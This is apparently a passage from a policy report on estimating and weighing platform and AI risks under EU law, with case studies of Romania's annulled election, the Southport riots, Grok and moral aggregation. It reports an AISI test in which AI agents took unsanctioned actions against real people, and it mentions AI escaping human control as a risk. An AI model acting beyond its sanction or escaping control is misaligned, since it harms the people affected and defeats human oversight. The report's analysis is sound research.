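Harm B depends on the few most capable people among those who would attempt an attack, not on the average novice. If AI made the decisive difference for only 1 person in 100, a group of 77 would have a 46 per cent chance (0.99^77) of including no such person. The trial also excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so it could not measure what AI adds to existing skill. But the participants' task was easier than an attacker's would be, because they were given a fully equipped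 laboratory and all the materials, and didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, and that newer specialised models make fewer errors in some of this work.

The trial did provide a rare test of expert judgement. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report asking 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the results before they were known. The median prediction was a success rate of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. Virologists did worst, with medians of 30 and 40 per cent, while people with strong forecasting records came closest, with 8 and 16 per cent. One trial is not enough to show who forecasts best, but the virologists made a large error despite knowing the subject.

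Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3 per cent, and it fell to 0.2 per cent after participants learned the results of the trial. The earlier panel had forecast 1.5 per cent if AI matched the virologists, which it had by then done. The two panels consisted of different people and answered slightly different questions, so their forecasts do not strictly contradict each other. Still, a regulator who had prepared to act on the 1.5 per cent figure once AI passed the test would have found the next panel's estimate only a fifth as high.

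### Counting near misses

A precursor is a smaller event that could have developed into a catastrophe but didn't. If every catastrophe of some kind begins with a precursor, its yearly probability is

precursors per year × chance that a precursor becomes a catastrophe.

If there are 20 precursors a year and each has a 1-in-20,000 chance of escalating, the annual probability of a catastrophe is about 1 in 1,000, as in Harm B. Three years would yield about 60 precursors, enough to estimate their frequency to within about a quarter. But if none of the 60 escalated, the rule of three would show only that the chance of escalation was below 1 in 20. An assessor would still need an event tree or expert judgement to support a figure as low as 1 in 20,000.

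Precursors of AI catastrophes are difficult to count in practice because, as Jackson and colleagues report, these near misses are poorly documented and incident records often omit what AI contributed. Some precursors of loss of control can now be counted, however. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August 2026 that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had taken unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains that AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safety filters, so the 8 per cent figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. The figure also depends on which models AISI chose to test, because 17 of the 19 recorded actions came from a single model.

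Part of a catastrophic risk can be measured by counting its precursors with the sampling methods that platforms use for prevalence harms. A regulator who has no reliable figure for the probability of the catastrophe itself can still use these counts to see whether precursors are becoming more common and whether a safeguard reduces them.

### The chance that the estimate is wrong

Every method so far produces a probability that holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this matters when the reported probability is very small. The full probability has two parts:

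P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed. If it is flawed, the reader puts the probability of the catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. The reader's overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

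The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if all journals received the same scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study they cite found errors in about 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. A risk estimate with correct arithmetic can also be wrong because the model leaves something out or the underlying theory doesn't apply.

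Suppose a risk model gives Harm B a probability of 1 in 1,000, but there is a 1-in-10 chance that the model omits an important route to the catastrophe, in which case the true probability is 1 in 100.

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0019

The probability nearly doubles. If the model's estimate had been 1 in a million instead, allowing for the same doubts would raise it to about 1 in 1,000. A company that claims a tiny probability of disaster therefore has to show that its calculation is extremely unlikely to be wrong.

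Ord and colleagues argue that although a flaw could also mean the risk is lower than reported, a very small probability has almost no room to fall. If the flaw in the example meant that Harm B was impossible, the probability would drop only from 0.001 to 0.0009. A weakness of the formula is that the chance of catastrophe under a flawed argument is usually a guess. A second, independent argument can reduce the dependence on that guess, since the guess would matter only if both arguments were flawed. Jackson and colleagues similarly recommend using several risk models with different assumptions. But models that share data or experts may also share mistakes, so agreement among them can be weaker evidence than it seems.

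### What a range does to the answer

Given so many doubts, an honest assessor will report a range. Suppose the yearly probability of Harm B could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, with each tenfold step equally likely. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. The middle value, with half the distribution on either side, is very different from the average:

median = √(0.00001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,160

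mean = (0.01 − 0.00001) ÷ ln(1,000) ≈ 0.00145, or about 1 in 690

Harm B's expected loss is about 3,200 life-years a year using the median probability, a third of Harm A's, and about 14,500 using the mean, nearly 50% more than Harm A's. The choice between the median and the mean therefore changes which harm ranks as larger, and it would do the same in a cost-benefit comparison. The mean is correct for expected harm in a given year, because the overall chance of the event is the average over all the probabilities it might have.

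About 90 per cent of that mean comes from the top third of the range, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Extending the upper end to 1 in 10 would make the mean more than seven times as large, while extending the lower end to one in a million would reduce it by only a quarter. The result therefore depends mostly on the highest probability the assessor is willing to consider, where evidence is scarcest. Murray and colleagues encountered a related problem. In two of their scenarios, expected damage appeared to fall when attackers used AI, partly because the simulated experts had given narrower and more symmetrical ranges than in the baseline. The Code of Practice allows providers to use a verbal score, which would hide such differences altogether.

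Real forecasters disagree just as widely. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the initial answers ran from 0.005 per cent to 1 per cent. For a catastrophe the size of Harm B, that range implies between 500 and 100,000 expected life-years lost a year, or between a twentieth of Harm A and ten times Harm A.

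## How accumulated small harms produce sudden political crises

The yearly total in Harm A is steady only if the minors' sleep losses are largely independent. One bad update to the feed can make millions of them lose sleep in the same week, just as a political campaign can send one false story to a whole electorate. Small harms that share a cause can produce a rare, very bad year, and sometimes a crisis far larger than their sum.

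### When small harms move together

Correlation measures how closely two people's losses rise and fall together. It is 0 if the losses are unrelated and 1 if they move in step. Suppose n people have losses with the same mean and standard deviation (sd), and every pair has the same correlation r. The relative spread of the total, meaning its standard deviation divided by its mean, is

relative spread = (sd ÷ mean) × √((1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n)

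Suppose the standard deviation of each minor's loss in Harm A equals the mean of 0.002 life-years. If the losses are uncorrelated, the expected total for 5 million minors is 10,000 life-years, with a standard deviation of only 4 or 5 life-years, or about 0.04 per cent. If the correlation between any two minors' losses is 0.01, the standard deviation rises to about 1,000 life-years, or 10 per cent. Nobody comparing two minors would notice so weak a correlation, but it makes the total for 5 million proportionally as variable as the total for 100 independent people. Adding more users barely reduces this relative spread, because in a large population it settles at √r times the relative spread of individual losses, where r is the correlation.

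The expected loss is still 10,000 life-years, so an assessor who reports only that figure will miss the correlation. The spread also doesn't show how bad a bad year could be. The total might vary by a tenth from year to year, or it might stay the same for 99 years out of 100 and double in the other one, when a faulty update or a coordinated campaign reaches everybody. Both patterns have a relative spread of about 10 per cent. In the second pattern, five years of perfectly accurate counts would have a 95 per cent chance of missing the bad year.

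Separate services can also fail together. Hacker and colleagues describe institutions that use different AI models trained on similar data, so the models make the same mistake at the same time. In finance, this herding makes markets more volatile under stress.

Still, doubling Harm A means losing only 10,000 more life-years, whereas the catastrophe in Harm B means losing 10 million. Correlation among small, countable harms makes unusually large totals more likely, but a crisis usually also requires a threshold beyond which a little more harm has a much larger effect.

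### Thresholds and slow erosion

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) describes a crowd in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would follow the first person, even though the average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51.

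A weak influence can therefore have a large effect. A false rumour that lowered one person's threshold from 2 to 1 would turn the broken window into a riot of 100, although a survey of the crowd would find almost no change in attitudes. Granovetter chose an unusually fragile crowd to make the point, and most real crowds would not depend on one person. Nobody can measure the thresholds beforehand. The model explains how a riot can happen without a large cause, but not how often that will occur.

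*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Decisive risk is the possibility of a sudden, enormous event, such as a superintelligent system escaping human control. Accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions, including manipulation, false content, cyberattacks and surveillance, which may build up over years, interact and weaken institutions until a further shock causes a collapse. That shock may be modest, so an investigator who looked only at it would miss most of the cause.

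Small harms accumulate only when they do damage faster than institutions repair it. Suppose 60 per cent of citizens trust their country's elections, false stories reduce that share by 2 percentage points a year, and good reporting and well-run elections restore 1 point. After 20 years, trust has fallen to 40 per cent, even though false stories never became more common. Kasirzadeh argues that the accumulative path deserves serious attention but leaves setting critical thresholds to other work, so assessors do not yet know what level of damage to watch for.

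### Romania's annulled election

Few people expected Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, to do well in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) cites polls that put him below 1 per cent at the start of November and at 10.6 per cent just before the vote. On 24 November he won the first round with 22.94 per cent, more than 2 million votes. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December after a recount. On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified a set of intelligence notes, and on 6 December, two days before the runoff, the court unanimously annulled the whole election. The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) sets out this sequence.

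The Intelligence Service alleged that a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts had become very active two weeks before the vote. Organisers used a Telegram channel to tell supporters what to post, which hashtags to add and how to alter copied videos so TikTok would treat them as original. A businessman, Bogdan Peșchir, had allegedly given more than €1 million to TikTok users through his account. Georgescu had declared that his campaign cost nothing.

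*Declassified documents from CSAT/Romania* (2024), a report by the state news agency Agerpres, covers the other declassified notes. The interior ministry described a paid campaign involving more than 100 influencers with over 8 million active followers in total. Their posts praised the qualities of a good president without naming anyone, while commenters supplied a candidate's name. Most of the influencers did not know whom they were promoting. Each post was therefore minor, at worst an unlabelled advertisement. The telecommunications service reported cyberattacks during the election but found no sign that anyone had compromised the voting data.

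The evidence of Russian involvement was weaker. The interior ministry noted that the influencers' script reused text from a campaign for a pro-Russian candidate in Moldova, and TikTok reported to the authorities that accounts affiliated with the Russian outlet Sputnik had targeted users in Romania and Moldova. These findings suggest Russian interest in the region but do not show that Russia ran or paid for Georgescu's campaign. An opinion article, Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025), argues that the documents contain no suggestion of foreign funding.

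The Constitutional Court relied on the declassified notes. According to *Annulment of the electoral process* (Dobrescu, 2025), the court found that unlabelled campaign material and the misuse of platform algorithms had misled voters and given one candidate an unfair advantage. It also found that his declaration of zero spending contradicted the notes. The court did not estimate how many votes this had changed.

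Georgescu took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which declared it inadmissible. This was mainly because the European Convention's right to free elections covers the choice of a legislature, and Romania's president is not part of one. The court therefore did not decide whether the evidence was good enough.

### What TikTok disclosed

TikTok's first figures were much smaller than the Intelligence Service's. According to the same intelligence note, TikTok told the authorities on 28 November that 1,183 accounts had used one of the campaign's hashtags in all their videos. Only 76 existed solely to promote Georgescu, and most of the others belonged to real people who supported him voluntarily. Another 83 accounts had posted 2,912 comments containing his name and a distinctive string of emojis. TikTok also confirmed that Peșchir had paid $381,000 to users who promoted Georgescu.

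Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) mentions a TikTok report about a network of 27,217 accounts in December 2024. The network had used a seller of fake engagement to post bulk comments supporting Georgescu and the nationalist party AUR. The figure is close to the 25,000 that the Intelligence Service alleged, but the two networks may not have been the same, and the comments may not have reached many voters before 24 November. TikTok also reported removing six covert influence networks aimed at Romanians during 2024 and more than 5,500 pieces of election-related content, according to Știrile ProTV's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok după alegerile din România*.

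Prosecutors charged Peșchir with 265 counts of voter bribery totalling $879,000, the investigative outlet VSquare reports. They also charged Georgescu with six offences, none of which concerned the TikTok campaign itself.

### How far the campaign changed votes

The Intelligence Service asserted that the TikTok campaign had secured Georgescu's first place. As evidence, its note cited the rise in his poll numbers while the accounts were active. But popularity also produces online activity, and many Romanians were angry with the two governing parties, whose candidates finished third and fifth.

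The interior ministry's note fits poorly with the Intelligence Service's claim. The ministry found no artificial amplification on TikTok up to 24 November, and dated the surge of hundreds of millions of views to after 25 November, when people had already voted. *Undermining democracy* (2024), a report by the Bulgarian-Romanian research group BROD, counts more than 100 million views of Georgescu's content in two months, or about five for each inhabitant of Romania. Some of those views presumably came from existing supporters or from people who disliked him.

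An experiment by the campaign group Global Witness found that TikTok's main feed strongly favoured Georgescu over his rival Elena Lasconi. Albert (2024) cautions in *TikTok and the Romanian elections* that it is unclear how much of the difference came from manipulation and how much from ordinary users' behaviour. A recommender system shows videos more widely when they hold people's attention, so it could favour a popular candidate without any fake accounts.

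In the official count, Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate, Prime Minister Marcel Ciolacu. To have put him in the runoff, the campaign would have had to win him about one in six of his votes, or somewhat fewer if those voters would otherwise have chosen Ciolacu. It may have won him that many, since few voters had heard of him a month earlier, but nobody has shown that it did.

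The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, addressed such cases in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025). It said that requiring proof that irregularities changed the result would set too high a hurdle for annulment. A court needs clearly established facts that raise genuine and objective doubts about the result. Many small irregularities can together justify annulment even if none would do so alone, so the court must assess them as a whole. The Commission did not judge the Romanian ruling, but it warned against relying solely on classified intelligence and asked courts to explain their reasoning with special care when they cannot count the affected votes.

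The same report lists Romania among the countries that appear to require a finding that irregularities more likely than not affected the result. The public evidence of hidden spending and unlabelled advertising is fairly strong, but the evidence that they changed who reached the runoff is much weaker, and the court's short ruling did little to connect them to the result. In November 2026, Agerpres reported that President Nicușor Dan, who won the repeat election, had promised to publish a report on the annulment but would not say when.

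### The Commission's case against TikTok

The European Commission opened a case on 17 December 2024 into whether TikTok properly assessed and mitigated risks to elections, according to its *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024). The Society for Computers & Law's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) lists the issues as manipulation of the recommender system, rules on political advertising, and attention to the regional and linguistic features of national elections. Whether TikTok breached Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA depends on how it handled these risks, regardless of whether any manipulation succeeded or the campaign gained Georgescu votes.

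The case was still open in October 2026, almost two years later. *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok după alegerile din România* (Dima, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that every later election in Europe was contributing evidence. The Commission can fine TikTok up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover if it finds a breach. The DSA sets no deadline for closing the case, and two Romanian members of the European Parliament complained in January 2026 that the Commission was reacting unacceptably slowly.

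### Southport and Grok

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old attacked a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England, and killed three girls. He was born in Cardiff, but within hours social media users shared a false name for him and claimed that he was a Muslim asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. The next evening a crowd attacked police and a mosque in Southport, and over the following week riots broke out in other towns, where some rioters attacked hotels housing asylum seekers.

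The UK House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, in *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), reported that false or unfounded claims about the attacker received 155 million impressions on X between 29 July and 9 August. That figure includes repeat views and views from outside the UK. By the end of August, police had made about 1,280 arrests. Even if several people rioted for each one arrested, the rioters would still have been a tiny fraction of those who saw the claims.

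Riots depend on the few people willing to join when hardly anyone else has, and on their finding one another. A false story can give them a grievance and a place to meet, and videos of the first riot can make people in other towns think that many others are ready to join. The worst violence came after a judge allowed the press to name the attacker on 1 August, so correcting the false name did not stop the riots. The police inspectorate for England and Wales later found no conclusive evidence that any particular group had planned and coordinated the riots. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, saw a clear connection between online activity and the violence, but its main powers over harmful content under the Online Safety Act were not yet in force.

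In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began using a Grok feature to undress people in photographs or put them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has been in litigation with X, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

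Many of these fake sexual images seriously harmed the people in them, so the harms in this episode were not all minor. As in the other episodes, though, its many harms had a common cause. Making such an image used to take effort and skill, and Grok removed that obstacle for every user of X at once. An assessor who projected the previous year's number of images forward would have underestimated the new total by a huge factor.

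Governments reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January 2026, and the European Commission opened a DSA case on 26 January. X first limited image generation on the platform to paying users, then announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. A single company could reduce the surge quickly because one feature had caused it, which was not true of the riots, since they continued on the streets regardless of what happened to the original posts.

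### Small effects on voters

Researchers who measure political persuasion usually find small effects. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Its best estimate of the average effect of contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate was zero. Foreign trolls using fake accounts should therefore find it even harder to change votes than professional campaigns do.

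In a paper in *Nature Communications*, Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) compared American Twitter users' exposure to posts by trolls at Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2016 with changes in the same people's survey answers. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and attitudes, polarisation or voting. Only 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of exposures, and those who saw the most posts were largely committed Republicans already. The study is observational and covers one platform, so it cannot exclude a small effect, but it is evidence against the idea that the trolls changed many votes.

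The large deactivation experiment of 2020 also measured political outcomes. Staying off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks had close to no effect on polarisation, turnout or trust in the election. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Donald Trump, but the result did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance.

Changing minds in American general elections is hard because most voters have a party and already know the candidates. Kalla and Broockman did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels give voters less guidance. Romania's first round, with more than a dozen candidates and an obscure independent, resembled a primary more than a contest between two famous nominees, so the findings from American general elections are weak evidence about Georgescu.

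An effect far too small for researchers to detect can decide a close election. In Romania, Lasconi beat Ciolacu to second place by about 2,700 votes out of some 9.2 million. If fewer than 1,400 people, about 0.015 per cent of voters, had switched from her to him, he would have qualified for the runoff against Georgescu instead. An experiment comparing two groups of 10,000 voters has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, roughly 90 times that shift.

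This reply is correct, but it applies to everything that influences voters. Rain in one region or a poor answer in a debate could also have moved 1,400 people. And most elections are not so close. If a disinformation campaign shifts the margin between two candidates by 0.1 percentage points, and every margin from a 10-point defeat to a 10-point victory is equally likely, the campaign will change the winner in about 1 election in 200.

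0.1 ÷ 20 = 0.005

In the other 199 elections, it changes nothing important. It shifts the vote only slightly on average in every election, and it rarely changes who governs. When it does, the effect is large, like the loss in Harm B. An assessor who recorded only the 0.1-point shift would treat a small chance of a stolen election as a minor nuisance.

Institutional reactions can also turn a small effect into a large one. In Romania, the Constitutional Court cancelled more than 9 million votes because of doubts about the campaign. If the manipulation had changed very little, most of the damage came from the response. The court may still have been right, since accepting a manipulated result could have been worse than cancelling the vote, and the Venice Commission requires courts to weigh the two before annulling an election. But a risk assessment that estimates only how many people a false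 story will persuade omits what courts, governments and rioters may do because of it.

### The crisis mechanism in the Digital Services Act

The DSA has an emergency power, Article 36, for harm that grows too fast for a yearly assessment to follow. Legislators added it late in the negotiations, after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. It applies when extraordinary circumstances lead to a serious threat to public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. The recitals mention armed conflict, terrorism, natural disasters and pandemics.

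The European Board for Digital Services, which consists of national regulators, must first recommend action. The Commission can then require one or more of the largest platforms to assess whether their services contribute significantly to the threat, take proportionate measures against that contribution, and report the results. A platform might change its recommender system or display official information prominently. The platform chooses the measures. The obligation lasts at most three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more. These limits matter because a government that could dictate what platforms amplify during a crisis could also use that power against its opponents.

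Article 36 would have been hard to apply to any of the three cases. The UK is outside the EU, and even a week of riots in one member state might not threaten a significant part of the Union. The Grok images violated many people's rights and dignity but hardly threatened public security. Article 34 lists elections and public security as separate concerns, so a distorted election would not automatically meet the test in Article 36.

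In Romania the Commission used its ordinary powers. According to Albert's chronology, it first requested information on 29 November, ordered the preservation of documents on 5 December and opened a formal case on 17 December, all after the first round of the election. The suspicious accounts had been highly active for only about two weeks before that round. In Southport, the first riot began a day after the attack. A procedure that needs a recommendation from 27 countries' regulators and then a Commission decision is better suited to a war or a pandemic than to a surge lasting days, for which platforms need measures ready beforehand. Article 48 provides for voluntary crisis protocols, which platforms and authorities can draw up and test in advance.

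## How severity is scaled and small harms are added up

An assessor who knows how likely a harm is must also decide how bad it would be. "Severity" can mean how much each victim loses, how much all the victims lose together, or whether anyone can undo the damage. How Harm A compares with Harm B depends on which meaning the assessor uses.

| | Harm A | Harm B |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 5 million a year | 250,000, if the catastrophe happens |
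| Loss per person | 0.002 life-years (17.5 hours) | 40 life-years |
| Total loss if it happens | 10,000 life-years a year | 10 million life-years |
| Expected loss | 10,000 life-years a year | 10,000 life-years a year |
| Reversible? | Partly, since the platform can change the feed | No |

If catastrophe B happens, it is 20,000 times as severe as A for each victim but only 1,000 times as severe in total, because A harms 20 times as many people. Multiplying severity by probability makes the two harms equal only if severity means total loss. If it means loss per person, B scores 0.04 (40 ÷ 1,000) and A scores 0.002, so B is 20 times as large. If it means the number of people harmed, B scores 250 and A scores 5 million. An assessor with accurate data can therefore rank either harm first, depending on how severity is defined.

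### Severity in the legal texts

Recital 79 of the DSA (Council of the EU, 2022) gives platforms three examples of what to consider: whether a harm may affect many people, whether it may be irreversible, and how difficult it would be to restore the earlier situation. None of these concerns how badly each person is hurt, but the list is not exhaustive, so a platform may consider that too.

Irreversibility is harder to apply than it looks. A teenager can't recover a lost night's sleep, so in one sense every loss in Harm A is as permanent as the deaths in Harm B, and only the situation causing the losses is reversible.

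The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights include harm per person in severity. Their commentary, reproduced in Shift's *Pillar 2*, defines severity by "scale, scope and irremediable character". Scale is how grave the harm is, scope is how many people it affects, and a harm is irremediable if nobody can restore the victims to their earlier position. Under the commentary, even a small company can have a severe impact and must then take corresponding measures. The EU's systemic-risk duties, by contrast, apply only to the largest platforms and the most capable models.

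Harm B is worse in scale and harder to remedy, while Harm A is wider in scope. The Principles provide no formula for combining the three criteria, so an assessor who needs a single severity category for a risk matrix has to invent a formula.

*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has a longer list, in Appendix 1.2.2, of six characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk. The risk may grow with a model's capabilities or its reach. It may materialise too fast for safeguards to keep up, trigger other risks in a cascade, or be difficult or impossible to reverse. A few actors or events may also cause disproportionate damage. A pandemic that began with an AI model's help would fit at least five of the six, while widespread loss of sleep clearly fits only reach. But the list is meant for identifying systemic risks, and counting matches would be a poor way to measure severity because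 a characteristic such as speed makes a harm harder to stop without making any one death worse.

The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents are not a severity scale, though they too could be mistaken for one. A provider has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. A cybersecurity breach presumably has a shorter deadline than a death because intruders may still be inside the system. The ten-day deadline applies regardless of how many people die.

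### Life-years and money

An assessor needs a common unit to add up lost sleep, illness and death. One such unit, the healthy life-year, combines the length of life with its quality. Each state of health gets a weight between 0, for death, and 1, for full health. The loss is the time spent in a state multiplied by the drop in weight. A minor who feels 10 per cent worse for 175 hours, a drop of 0.1 in weight, loses 17.5 healthy hours, the figure in Harm A.

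Researchers usually derive the weights by asking people to compare states of health. Small errors in the weights matter much more for Harm A than for Harm B, because nearly all the loss in B comes from deaths, and the weight of death is fixed. If the minors felt 5 per cent worse instead of 10 per cent, Harm A would be half as large. Harm B depends more on the victims' ages. If they had only eight healthy years left instead of 40, the total would fall from 10 million life-years to 2 million, with the same number of deaths.

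Economists often use money instead. The value of a statistical life is based on what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $80 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk, they would together pay $8 million to prevent one death on average. That is about the value that the US Environmental Protection Agency was using in 2015, according to Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*. An analyst multiplies it by the expected number of deaths. For Harm B, that gives

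1/1,000 × 250,000 × $8 million = $2 billion a year.

Harm A kills nobody, so the same method, which prices only deaths, values it at zero and excludes it from the comparison. But if $8 million is the value of 40 life-years, each is worth $200,000, and the 10,000 life-years lost in A are also worth $2 billion.

The method also works only for small risks. Someone certain to die might pay everything they had to be saved, but that sum would be a poor guide to the value of removing a tiny risk. Rheinberger and Treich report that the judge Richard Posner tried to price human extinction in the year 2100 by multiplying a future population of 12 billion by $28 million each, which comes to $336 quadrillion. He deliberately chose a high value per life to account for the horror of extinction, so the total partly reflects his own moral judgement.

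Neither unit captures much of some harms. A woman who never learns that strangers are sharing a fake sexual image of her loses no healthy life-years, but they have violated her dignity. Romania's annulled election caused few deaths, if any, but millions of people lost a vote they had already cast. An economist could ask voters what they would pay for an honest election, but richer voters could offer more, and elections are supposed to count everyone equally. Many of the harms listed in Article 34 of the DSA are of this kind. AI systems that escaped human control could also cause a catastrophe of this kind by ending people's power to govern themselves without killing anyone.

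### Whether small harms can outweigh a death

Measured in life-years, Harm A is as bad as 250 people a year dying 40 years early. One such death then equals 17.5 lost hours for each of 20,000 teenagers. Anyone who adds up life-years treats these losses as equal, but philosophers disagree about whether adding them up this way makes moral sense.

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends full aggregation, the view that enough small harms can outweigh any large one. His argument runs as follows:

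1. Enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle.
2. Enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and so on through ever worse injuries, until enough people suffering some terrible mutilation is worse than one death.
3. If X is worse than Y, and Y is worse than Z, then X is worse than Z.
4. Therefore, enough mild headaches are worse than one death.

An opponent has to reject one of the first three statements. The last step of the second is the easiest to doubt, because death seems different in kind from any injury, but rejecting it implies that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe, which Norcross thinks nobody can seriously believe. Someone who rejects the third statement could hold that a million broken legs are worse than one death, 10 billion headaches are worse than the broken legs, and the death is worse than the headaches.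 A trolley driver who had to choose among the three would then have no best option, since another would always be better.

Norcross argues that most people already accept a similar trade on the roads. A US speed limit of 50 miles per hour would very probably save many lives each year, and the main sacrifice would be convenience, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose it. Drivers' acceptance of the risk can't fully justify this, because some of the victims are children, or people who die from the extra pollution. Nor is it enough that nobody can identify the victims, since a governor who bombed a ruined city with a handful of survivors would do wrong even if nobody could ever find out who they were.

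The best-known example used against full aggregation comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room and is receiving very painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes, and the match has an hour left. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. No one suffers the viewers' combined annoyance, however large it is. Each viewer would miss 15 minutes of football, and none could reasonably ask Jones to endure an hour of shocks to avoid that.

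The case is persuasive, but its underlying principle cannot simply be that no one person suffers the total harm. No one suffers two deaths either, yet nearly everyone would save two strangers rather than one. A view that rejects adding up harms and always favours the person with the most to lose also has trouble with serious but lesser harms. Tomlin (2017) points out in *On limited aggregation* that it would have us save one person from death rather than any number from paralysis.

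### Counting only the relevant harms

Limited aggregation is an attempt to keep both judgements. Scanlon suggested that numbers should matter only when the smaller harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the larger one. Paralysis is relevant to death and a headache is not, so enough cases of paralysis can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. Frances Kamm's Principle of Irrelevant Utilities similarly excludes gains and losses that are too small compared with what others have at stake.

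*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) turned the idea into a procedure. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to be helped. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. It counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim competing with it. We should then add up the strength of the claims that count in each group and help the group with the largest total.

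Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, judges whether a claim is strong enough to count by asking whether we could sympathise with a person's wish to put their own claim first. Hardly anyone would sympathise with a teenager who put getting 17.5 hours back ahead of a stranger's life. Limited aggregation would therefore favour preventing the deaths in Harm B, if we could do so for certain, over preventing Harm A, even if A affected 5 billion minors.

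The result would be different if the 10,000 life-years in A came from 250 suicides and no lost sleep, because those claims would be as strong as the claims in B. A regulator who accepts limited aggregation therefore needs to know how harm is distributed among users, because the average of 0.002 life-years per minor is the same under either distribution.

The first of two main criticisms of the view is that it can lead choices in a circle. Suppose ten severe impairments outweigh one death, ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment, and mild impairments are too minor to count against a death. We should then save ten people from severe impairment over one from death, 200 from mild impairment over those ten, and the one from death over those 200. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve does not solve the problems this causes. Tomlin finds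 the defenders' replies convincing, on the grounds that what we ought to choose can depend on which options are available.

Tomlin has a different objection, which he calls the anchoring problem. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to some other claim, but when people in the same group have different amounts at stake, it is unclear which claim to use for the comparison. One option is the strongest claim on the opposing side. Suppose again that ten people facing severe impairment narrowly outweigh one dying person, and add 200 people facing mild impairment to each side. The 200 who join the dying person count because the strongest claim against them is severe impairment, while the other 200 do not count because the strongest claim against them is death. The rule now favours the dying person's group, although the same claims were added to both sides.

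Measuring each claim against the strongest claim on either side leads to a different absurdity, in which a group can lose because someone with more at stake joins it. Two hundred people facing mild impairment outweigh ten facing severe impairment. If a dying person joins the 200, the 200 milder claims no longer count, because mild impairment is not relevant to death. Only the dying person's claim then remains on that side, and the ten severe impairments outweigh it.

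Mann's *The relevance view* defends and extends limited aggregation in reply to such criticism. The view works well when all the victims on a given side lose the same amount, as in Harm A and Harm B. But with a real feed, most teenagers lose a little sleep and a few lose much more, so an assessor would soon face mixed groups like Tomlin's.

### When everyone bears only a risk

Philosophers' rescue cases usually have known victims and certain losses. A regulator more often has to compare risks, and this makes it much less clear whose claim is strongest. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, built another argument for full aggregation from this difficulty:

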